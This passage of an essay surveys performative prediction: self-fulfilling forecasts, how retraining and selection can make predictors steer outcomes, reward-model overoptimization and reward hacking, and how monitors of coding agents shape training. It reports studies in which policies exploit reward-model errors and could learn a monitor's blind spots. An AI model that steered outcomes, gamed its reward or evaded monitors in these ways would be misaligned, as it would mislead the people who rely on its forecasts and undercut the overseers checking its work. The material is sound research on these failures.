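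The "Imps" example is harder for the accuracy-first view to handle. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each comes out with chance 1 − 0.5x, where x is her confidence that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected squared errors add up to 2.5. If she is certain that no child is in front of her, all ten will come out and she can predict them perfectly, so her total error is 1, all of it from being wrong about the first child. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe. Forecasters scored on their total over many questions can likewise do better by reporting a blatant falsehood on one question if it makes the others easier to predict.

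Konek and Levinstein answer that a state of belief and the act of adopting it need different standards. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper has made a mistake, but if it doesn't match the notes, the detective has. Beliefs are like the notes, so they are good when they fit the world, and changing the world doesn't make them better. As states, all of Bob's possible levels of confidence are acceptable, because each matches the chance of success that comes with it. But if he wants only accuracy, the best levels to adopt are certainty that he will succeed and certainty that he will fail. Taking the bribe would be a good act for Emily, but it would leave her in an irrational state, because her own evidence would show that the child is there.

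Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, agrees about which beliefs are rational but thinks this verdict leaves the theory without its foundation. In her example, which has the same structure as Leap, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can. She argues that a confidence of 0.5 is permissible. You might have good evidence, perhaps from observing yourself, that you stay uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information is also symmetrical between success and failure. And it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. Aiming for accuracy would nevertheless rule out 0.5. Carr concludes that rational belief follows the evidence and does not aim at truth in the ordinary sense of trying to bring about true beliefs. Defenders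 of the usual scoring arguments therefore need some other justification for judging a belief as if it had no effects.

*Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, by Marxen, makes the same point with the example of a car trader. A car is worth its market price, however it came to have that price, but a trader who knows that buying the car will change its price should take this into account. Likewise, if the rules of belief are a means of acquiring accuracy, it is hard to see why they should ignore how a belief will affect its own accuracy. Konek and Levinstein's distinction gives the intuitive verdicts, but this objection seems to identify a real weakness in it. Even if fit with the world explains why a belief is accurate, that does not explain why someone pursuing accuracy should disregard a known way to get more of it.

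Others keep the link to consequences and try to explain away the awkward cases. Marxen reports that Richard Pettigrew holds that people condemn Emily's bribe because they rely on a rule of thumb, "fit the evidence", which works well except in bizarre cases. Marxen replies that self-fulfilling beliefs are ordinary. For example, a student named Sony has even odds of doing the unpleasant preparation for a mathematics course, and his record shows that he gives up whenever he is sure of doing badly. The evidence supports a confidence of 0.5 that he will do badly, which carries a penalty of 0.25. If he were certain of it, the penalty would be almost zero, because he would skip the work and fail. Similarly, a teacher who became certain of missing tomorrow's class would email the students and then have no reason to go.

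James Joyce adds a requirement he calls ratifiability. As Marxen describes it, a more accurate alternative counts against a belief only if someone who had adopted the alternative would still consider it best. This resolves the Imps case, because after taking the bribe Emily would do even better by admitting that the child is there. It doesn't help Sony, who is certain he will fail and so has no error to correct.

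The same test applies to the newspaper's forecasts. Printing 1 for the first bank is not ratifiable, because 0.8 is the more accurate number once the paper has printed 1, so that option cannot count against the honest 0.6. For the bank with three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all ratifiable, and the test then compares their expected penalties. This would rule out 0.6, whose expected penalty is 0.24 against 0.09 for each of the others, but would not favor either 0.1, which leaves the bank fairly safe, or 0.9, which probably ruins it. Bob's confidence itself changes his chances, so he cannot jump with one degree of belief and hold another, whereas the editor can print 1 while privately believing 0.8. Whether a trained model would ever learn to make such a report depends on how its training treats the outcomes that its reports produce.

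## How retraining can settle or steer a predictor

Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and starts by printing 0.9 for each of them. With the response f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, 75 percent of the banks suffer a run. The editor refits the forecast to these results and prints 0.75 the next season, when 67.5 percent suffer a run. After another refit, the share falls to 63.75 percent. With each further refit, the forecasts get closer to 0.6, the value at which the forecast matches the share of banks that suffer a run.

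A rival newspaper tries many versions of its forecaster at once, each in its own towns, and keeps the one with the lowest average Brier penalty. A version that always prints a probability of 1 averages 0.20, while one that always prints 0.6 averages 0.24. Luck can easily hide a gap that small, and each version needs about 420 towns before the gap is twice its standard error. With enough towns, the rival settles on announcing a run at every bank, and 80 percent of the banks have one. Both newspapers were trying to lower the same penalty, and neither set out to cause runs.

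### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues put the first paper's procedure into a general form. A model has parameters θ, and the distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that appear once someone deploys that model. If ℓ(θ; z) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that it brings about. Changing θ affects this risk through both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one brings about. For the bank, θ is the forecast q, and under D(q) a run occurs with probability f(q), so a forecast of 0.6 is stable and a forecast of 1 is optimal.

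If repeated retraining, also called repeated risk minimization, converges, it converges to a stable model, because each round picks the model that best fits only the data that already exist. Oesterheld and colleagues note that under a strictly proper score, each new forecast is f of the last one, where f maps a forecast to the probabilities that result from making it.

It may never come to rest. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

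ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two distributions is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be shifted to turn one into the other. Raising the bank forecast by 0.1 shifts 0.05 of probability from "no run" to "run", so ε is 0.5. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives another name for ε, the "performative effect".

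The strong convexity γ is the least the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. When γ is large, the loss is like a steep bowl, and a small change in the data cannot move its lowest point far. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when either the parameters or the data change. For the Brier penalty (q − y)², where y is 1 for a run and 0 otherwise, the slope is 2(q − y), so γ and β are both 2. The condition becomes ε < 1, which the bank meets. The proof also shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 here. This is why the first paper's error halved every season.

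*Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three conditions fails. Neural networks usually fail the convexity condition, so the theorem describes them only loosely. Heitzig's startup fails the sensitivity condition near its unstable fixed point, so the founder's prospects depend on the number someone chose to start retraining.

Even when retraining converges on a stable model, the outcome it helps produce may be bad. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which a stable model has nearly the lowest possible performative risk, which is reassuring when influence is weak. But a low risk only means that the forecasts score well. In our bank example, the chance of a run would have been 30 percent if the newspaper had printed a forecast of 0, but honest retraining settles on a forecast of 60 percent, which makes the chance of a run 60 percent.

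### What retraining favours when feedback is strong

Online platforms may have far more influence than the convergence condition allows. A video service that expects people to watch a video for a long time will display it more prominently, and people then watch more of it. For this kind of case Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average watch time is

αs + βh,

where h is the predicted watch time and s is a "stable signal", such as the video's quality, that doesn't depend on the model. (This β is the strength of the feedback and has nothing to do with smoothness.) Retraining replaces h with αs + βh, over and over.

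If α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the prediction counts nine times as much as quality. Each round multiplies the original prediction's influence by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the quality, s. After 22 rounds, about a tenth of the original influence is left, and the predictions eventually approach s. The first model's bias fades however strong it was, because later rounds add no new bias.

At β = 1 or above, the predictions no longer settle by themselves. With β = 2, any initial error doubles every round. Hardt's remedy is regularization, a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges whenever the size of β is less than 1 + δ. If β = 2 and δ = 4, the predictions settle at αs/3. The actual watch times are 5αs/3, five times what the model predicts, but the predictions still rank the videos correctly by quality. That may be enough for a video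 feed, but it would not help depositors, who need an accurate number.

The ranking result also depends on feedback being equally strong for every video. Under Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, with no regularization, a video with a stable component of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.2 settles at 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. One with a stable component of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.5 settles at 1.6. The worse video ranks higher because it gains more from promotion, and I see no reason to expect real videos to gain equally.

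Two rounds of retraining can also be enough to calculate the stable forecast without retraining further. Hardt shows that if the response is linear and stays the same over time, both the feedback and the stable signal can be calculated from three successive models. The newspaper's first three forecasts were 0.9, 0.75 and 0.675, so the changes were −0.15 and −0.075. Dividing the second change by the first gives the slope of the response, 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.9 from 0.75 leaves the constant, 0.3, and the stable forecast is 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This calculation fails if readers' trust in the newspaper changes between seasons.

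Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained on a mixture of real text and the previous model's output. If a tenth of each round's data is real text, the gap between the model and the real text shrinks by a tenth per round. With no real text, the model does not change. The analysis assumes unlimited data in every round, so it leaves out the errors that build up when each model learns from a finite sample of the last one's output.

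### Why the usual gradient does not steer

Developers rarely refit a large model from scratch. They adjust its parameters by gradient descent, and the slope they follow determines whether the forecast moves to 0.6 or to 1. At a forecast of 0.9, the actual risk is 0.75. With the outcomes held fixed, the average slope of the Brier penalty is 2(0.9 − 0.75) = 0.3, so gradient descent lowers the forecast. But when the forecast's effect on outcomes is included, the expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1q, which has a slope of −0.1, so gradient descent on this penalty would raise the forecast.

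Ordinary training on observed outcomes uses the first slope. Programmers call this a stop-gradient because the calculation stops before accounting for how the forecast affected the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that, under suitable conditions, this kind of training settles at an honest forecast if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps.

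Small steps can settle even where full refitting cannot. If the response is f(q) = 1 − q, full refitting from a forecast of 0.3 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. Moving against the slope by 0.05 times its size instead takes the forecast from 0.3 to 0.34, then to 0.372, and on towards 0.5.

Reinforcement learning on live scores, by contrast, moves the forecast to 1. If a policy-gradient method tries random variations around 0.9, the slightly higher forecasts score slightly better on average, so the method drifts upward. Q-learning estimates the average score of each possible forecast and picks the best, which is 1. Treutlein and Hudson point out that both methods optimize the score with the forecast's effect on the outcome included. The danger comes from scoring live forecasts, not from reinforcement learning itself. If the algorithm trains on questions that were settled years ago, no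 forecast can change the answers, so the two slopes are the same.

The choice of comparison also matters when developers judge a forecaster by its regret, the amount by which some rival would have outscored it. Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast of 1 and 80 percent of the banks suffer a run. On those same banks, a rival who privately forecast 0.8 would average a penalty of 0.16 against the newspaper's 0.20, so the comparison favours accuracy. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under mild conditions, low regret of this kind goes together with low prediction error. If developers instead score the rival on the outcomes that publishing its own forecasts would have produced, its average penalty rises to 0.22, so the comparison favours the newspaper's forecast of 1.

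### Selection can find what gradients miss

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reported the first experiments to test learning algorithms for this behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a change exists whenever the change would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from a particular learner if that learner would not come to act on it more often than by chance, even with plenty of capacity and training. The team wanted to know what would make a learner start acting on an incentive that had been hidden from it.

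In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other number loses all its randomness in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes a later prediction easier.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers set the agent to maximize only the current reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

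Plain gradient-based training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With this addition, large populations often failed, and frequent replacement made failure more likely. The individual learners were still short-sighted, but the copying favored those that happened to have made their own future easier.

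A longer time horizon is part of the explanation, but failures occurred even when replacement happened after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that move when agents are compared. To test whether this correlation alone could produce cooperation, the team tried Q-learning with no population and no concern for future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. The runs began with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without this rigged start, the agent always learned to defect. The correlation can therefore mislead a short-sighted learner, but the experiment gives little idea of how often it would.

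Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often, so users' interests and the mix of users would drift somewhat under any training method. Over 20 trials, population-based training with 20 learners produced more accurate predictions than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and shifted the audience faster towards a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60 percent accuracy. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

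The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so if a learner makes one copy easier to predict, the next learner there gets the benefit. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with replacement at every step still cooperated as much as 20 percent of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed. In the recommender, swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training, and it made learning harder when population-based training was not used. The copies had developed different audiences, so a learner that suited one copy fitted the next one poorly.

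The agent in the prisoner's dilemma has only one adjustable number, which leaves no room for a plan.

### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

A more capable predictor might model its own influence, and some people have argued that it would then behave like an agent. In one version of the argument, engineers train a powerful model to predict what a camera in their laboratory will record, and they consult its predictions when making decisions. An accurate prediction must still be correct after the engineers have read it. Often several predictions will meet this condition, and some will be easier to get right than others. According to the argument, training for accuracy will therefore produce a model that outputs the easiest one.

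Imagine that Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and looks up the model's prediction of what she will do. If the model predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. Either prediction would be true, so whether they became enemies or friends would depend on which outcome was simpler to predict.

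Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores the same worry through a fictional machine that answers questions about the future. An engineer in the story argues that the machine's answer isn't really separate from the observation it predicts. Asking how likely the observation is, given the answer, is then like asking how likely an event is, given that it happens. If so, a machine that took its own upcoming answer into account might rate every answer it considered as equally likely to be correct.

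One reply is that a model can't take its answer into account before computing it. Today's learning algorithms also give a model no special information about itself, so it might treat its own past predictions like any other data. This is a reasonable guess about simple systems, but a model trained on enough records of its own predictions could learn that they affect people, as it learns anything else. The reply is stronger if it is about training, because even a model that had learned of its influence would need some reason to use it.

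The slope of the penalty provides no such reason. Suppose readers ignore any forecast below 0.7, which leaves the bank with even odds of a run, but panic at any higher number, which makes a run certain. Then 0.5 and 1 are both correct, and 1 scores better, with a penalty of zero instead of 0.25. The agent argument implies that training will find 1, but gradient descent from 0.6 goes to 0.5 and stays there, because the slope at 0.5 is −1 when a run happens and 1 when it doesn't, which averages to zero. A more complicated model might have an internal setting that determines which correct forecast it outputs, but gradient descent can adjust this setting only through the same slope, so on average it doesn't push the setting towards the future that is easier to predict.

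The person who proposed the laboratory argument later withdrew it on similar grounds. If a model outputs story A 70 percent of the time and story B 30 percent, and people make each one come true, the model trains on 70 percent A and 30 percent B. It may get better at the details of both, but this training doesn't shift it towards B just because B is easier.

That balance is easily upset, though. Suppose B always happens when the model predicts it, but a prediction of A fails one time in a hundred and B happens instead. If the model predicts B 30 percent of the time, B will happen 30.7 percent of the time. Retrained on those outcomes, the model predicts B slightly more often, and with repeated retraining it eventually predicts only B. This happens even though nobody searched for the more reliable self-fulfilling prediction and no score rewarded it. Something similar could happen to a person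 who likes to follow a model's predictions about their own behaviour. Each prediction might make their behaviour a little more regular, and the next model would be trained on that more regular behaviour.

People who disagree about credit assignment often disagree about this distinction. When developers publish a prediction, wait for the result and train on it, the training leaves self-fulfilling prophecies in place because they come true and leave no error to correct. People commonly claim that such training always encourages these prophecies, but it does not credit the model for having made the future easier to predict, which a steering incentive requires.

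### How steering could still arise

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a predictor could start steering even if no gradient passes through the world. Developers might build powerful models with a method that doesn't rely on gradients. Selection could also produce steering, and it requires no new methods. Hudson mentions population-based training and economic competition, in which customers might move to whichever forecaster has the best record. Treutlein and Hudson add the search for good training settings. If developers compare learning algorithms by their total loss during a live trial, they will prefer one that steers, even if every update inside it uses a stop-gradient.

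Choosing among saved versions of a model (checkpoints) carries the same risk only if each version's own forecasts have shaped the outcomes that determine its score. This can't happen with a fixed set of old questions, or in a trial where one version publishes its forecasts while the others forecast the same events privately. Competition is also less worrying when many forecasters share the influence. In Treutlein and Hudson's simplified prediction market, where the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, a trader with little weight does best by being accurate. If every trader has little weight, the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

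A model could also search through many possible forecasts and output the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to during training. If the search takes account of how people will respond, the model will choose 1 for the first bank, however carefully the developers computed their gradients. A model that searches only for correct forecasts would not exaggerate, but it still has to settle on one when there are several. Treutlein and Hudson would prefer this kind of search to one for the best score, since its forecasts at least match what the model expects. They warn that looking for fixed points may itself involve optimizing outcomes, and that the fixed point the model finds will depend on where the search starts and how it works.

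The last route begins with training data that look safe. On historical questions the response function is flat, so if the chance of a run was 0.3, the honest forecast and the best-scoring forecast are both 0.3. A model that has learned to report what it expects and a model that has learned to maximize its expected score will therefore give identical answers on every training question. Their answers differ only after deployment, when readers begin to respond and the second model prints 1 where the first prints 0.6. Hudson treats this as a problem of generalization, since training neither rewarded nor discouraged steering. Gradient descent might well favour the honest model because it is simpler, but a perfect record on old questions would be no evidence that it had.

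## What happens when a reward model becomes the target of training

Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. People make their choices before this training starts, so the predictions cannot change those choices. The reward model's influence begins later, when developers use its scores to train a second model, called the policy, or to choose among the policy's answers.

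Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 percent. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. This is the logarithmic score again, so the fitting favours honest predictions. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave them unchanged.

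The policy then trains to raise its average score. The most common objective, according to Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, is

average score − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference, usually the same policy before this stage of training. It is the average, over answers that the trained policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero if the two policies are identical. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the reference gave one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. The weight β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

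A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy as it is. It generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Why high scores collect upward errors

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are normally distributed with the same variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a formula that makes an answer's expected quality half its score in this case, with each measured from its average. If one point is one standard deviation of quality, the top-scoring answer out of 100 will score about 3.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 points above average. The errors cancel out across all 100 answers, but the top-scoring answer probably won partly because its error was positive.

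Reinforcement learning does the same thing gradually. It makes high-scoring answers more common, whether the scores reflect quality or the reward model's errors. The trained policy therefore produces many answers that the reward model overrates and few that it underrates.

Random errors of this kind cannot make quality fall, because stronger selection still raises quality, though by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy starting to produce answers unlike any that people compared. For example, if the longer answer was usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length anyone wants. Developers use the term "overoptimization" for training past the point where true quality starts to fall.

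### The measured rise and fall

Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimized against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. As their measure of distance they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two curves fitted the gold score, measured from its starting level:

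best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain and b the rate at which the proxy's errors use it up. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the number of samples fixes d. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first curve gives:

| Samples per prompt | Distance d | Change in true quality |
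|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks at about 147 samples and returns to its starting level at 24 million, while the proxy score keeps rising. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls, but it peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

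Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies lost less quality to overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance, whatever their size. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early, though the team warned that this might depend on their settings. The gold model is also a limited stand-in for people, because it cannot show what happens when people choose an answer that only appears to do what they want.

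Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues tested three of these methods on policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and found the same rise and fall. When the penalty allowed the policy to move far from its starting point, quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

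### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. A policy that stays close to its starting point cannot select very strongly, which gives the first limit. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, reveal nothing about the rest. The theorem suggests letting K grow in step with log M. It puts a ceiling on the best possible result, but whether quality falls beyond that point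 depends on the proxy's errors.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward rose roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the results for that proxy can't show which of the two formulas is right. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted better.

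Extra data helps slowly, because increasing the number of comparisons M by a factor of 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged policy, so they do not show whether the rule also holds for a policy in training.

Larger models do not eliminate reward hacking either. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 11.9 percent residual hacking in its best case, which combined a 32-billion-parameter model, an improved reward and clean data.

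### Biases that pass into the trained model

Many of a reward model's errors are systematic. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. In one test, each model chose between a wrong answer to a school maths problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model picked the correct answer no more often than chance when it was concise, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to reject a correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

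The models also penalized expressions of doubt. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it came without the words "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such words to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. The same fix did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user.

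Language models that serve as judges or critics can have similar faults. JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark used in *BiasReducer* (2026), tests whether judges favour answers for qualities such as an assertive tone or an appeal to authority.

Training can greatly magnify a small bias. Under the objective above, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/β). Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used a β of 0.02 in the main experiment of *Reward Bias Substitution*. At that value, if two answers are initially equally likely and one scores a tenth of a point higher, the best policy makes the higher-scoring answer about 150 times as likely as the other. Real training may stop well short of this. But a test of ranking accuracy can miss the danger, because a lead of a hundredth of a point and a lead of a whole point produce the same ranking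 but, under this formula, very different policies.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a reward model and subtracted points for every token the policy wrote. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy held. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers explain that it blocked one way to earn points and redirected the training towards another.

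They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a real fix from a shift of this kind, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The harm appears only in the answers the policy gives after training against the corrected reward. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

### Better judges, worse policies

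A judge that does better on a fixed test may still train a worse policy if the test misses what matters. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found this in creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right 79 percent of the time. They then used its labels to train two kinds of smaller judge, one that gave only a verdict and one that wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size.

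When the judges were used to train policies, the order usually reversed. In seven of eight matched pairs, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67 percent of the time. Even among reasoning judges, training with a version that was 79.2 percent accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version that was 82.3 percent accurate.

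The cause is unclear, because the two kinds of judge also had different training. The gold judge was also verdict-only and came from the same model family, so it may have shared the preferences of the judges it favoured. When a different judge compared stories from the two kinds of policy, the verdict-only side won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Highly rated policies could also produce repetitive writing. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line.

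### What a frozen reward model contributes

Developers usually hold the reward model fixed while the policy trains. In *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, frozen reward models judged knockout tournaments among the policy's answers for 100 training steps, and each answer's final rank became its reward.

A frozen reward model has no incentive to steer the policy, but it still shapes it. If it overrates stories with a certain opening line, the policy will occasionally write that line, score well and learn to write it more often. The policy finds the reward model's errors by trying different outputs, and those errors determine how it changes. If developers subtract a monitor's suspicion scores from the reward, the policy can find the monitor's blind spots in the same way. Whether a frozen reward model could still count as an agent depends on what agency requires.

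If the policy searches for the reward model's errors, a more capable policy might find them sooner. The evidence is mixed. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and their 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. In earlier work, Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

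Developers can freeze a reward model during each training run and still select among reward models between runs. Raychev and colleagues' results give them a good reason to try several and keep the one that trains the best policy. That reward model is then chosen for its effects on the policy, which is a steering incentive even though no run changed its parameters.

### When the results of training reach the reward model

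The usual remedy for overoptimization is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, refit the reward model and train again. If each round covers an equal share of the total distance d, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts that k rounds improve the final score by b × d × log k. The second round would add 0.69bd and the fourth only 0.29bd.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a gold model in place of human raters. In the first round, the policy's gold score eventually fell below its starting level. Later rounds avoided this collapse, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimization. A policy that had already overoptimized was hard to repair, and the best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the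 policy from its original state each round.

Like the newspaper's yearly refits, this procedure gives the reward model no credit for steering, but the policy's answers still affect the next reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) split the full slope of the policy's objective into two parts. The first treats the reward model as fixed. The second, which standard training leaves out, describes how the policy's answers will change the reward model and therefore the policy's future scores. They argue that without the second part, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and the resulting data can reinforce them. In their small simulations, this failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. That may be why Wolf and colleagues, who refitted a whole network to all the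 accumulated data, saw improvement instead.

The proposed remedy is to put the second part back. If the labels are accurate, an overrated answer will lose points once the reward model trains on it, so accounting for this reduces the policy's incentive to give that answer. On 817 questions, a version with access to the true preferences beat standard training by 440 to 256, with the rest tied. A more realistic version, which estimated the correction from changes in the reward model, won by only 242 to 201. The remedy also gives the policy an incentive to steer the reward model, and how safe that is depends on how accurate the labels are. If answers could fool the people who label them, the same correction would favour answers that train the reward model to overrate them.

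In principle, a reward model can acquire the same incentive as the editor who makes bank runs more predictable, even if nobody intends it. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), simulated bodies learn to walk and run from a learned reward. The method adjusts the reward's parameters to fit comparisons between samples of the behaviour that those parameters produce. Following the gradient through this whole chain can also lower the loss by changing the behaviour so that the comparisons become easier to predict. A perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.69 if people split evenly over each pair, but only 0.33 if 90 percent prefer the same sample.

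Other designers reward influence on purpose. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write reward functions. They used each function to train its own policy, then rewarded the language model for that policy's success on separate validation tasks. On types of household task absent from training, policies trained with the resulting rewards succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for policies rewarded only for finishing the task.

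The reward functions combine simple measurements, such as whether the policy finished the task and how good its early, middle and late steps were. One example in the paper subtracts a third of the late-step score, so a policy loses points when those steps are good. That would be wrong as a description of good work, but the model that writes the functions is scored only on how well the policies perform after training on them.

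## How monitors shape training and decisions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepares to delete branches from a server that other people may also be using. Suppose a monitor reads the command and gives it a suspicion score of 0.6 out of 1. The score's effect depends on what the developers have connected it to.

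If software only logs the score, the command still deletes the branches, and the score has no effect unless someone reads the log. If the alarm goes to a person, the effect depends on whether that person sees it in time and believes it. IT Brief describes a monitor at OpenAI that reviews coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their end and alerts staff, who can investigate but can't undo everything. If the alarm blocks the command, the branches survive. If developers train the model on the alarm, that training can change how the model treats every later user, including those whose sessions no monitor will read.

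Inspecting a monitor can't reveal how much influence it has, because that depends on how its score is used. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.6. Changing only that score, as in Biggs's test for self-fulfilling prophecies, would alter almost nothing if software just logs it, but would alter the model itself if developers train on it.

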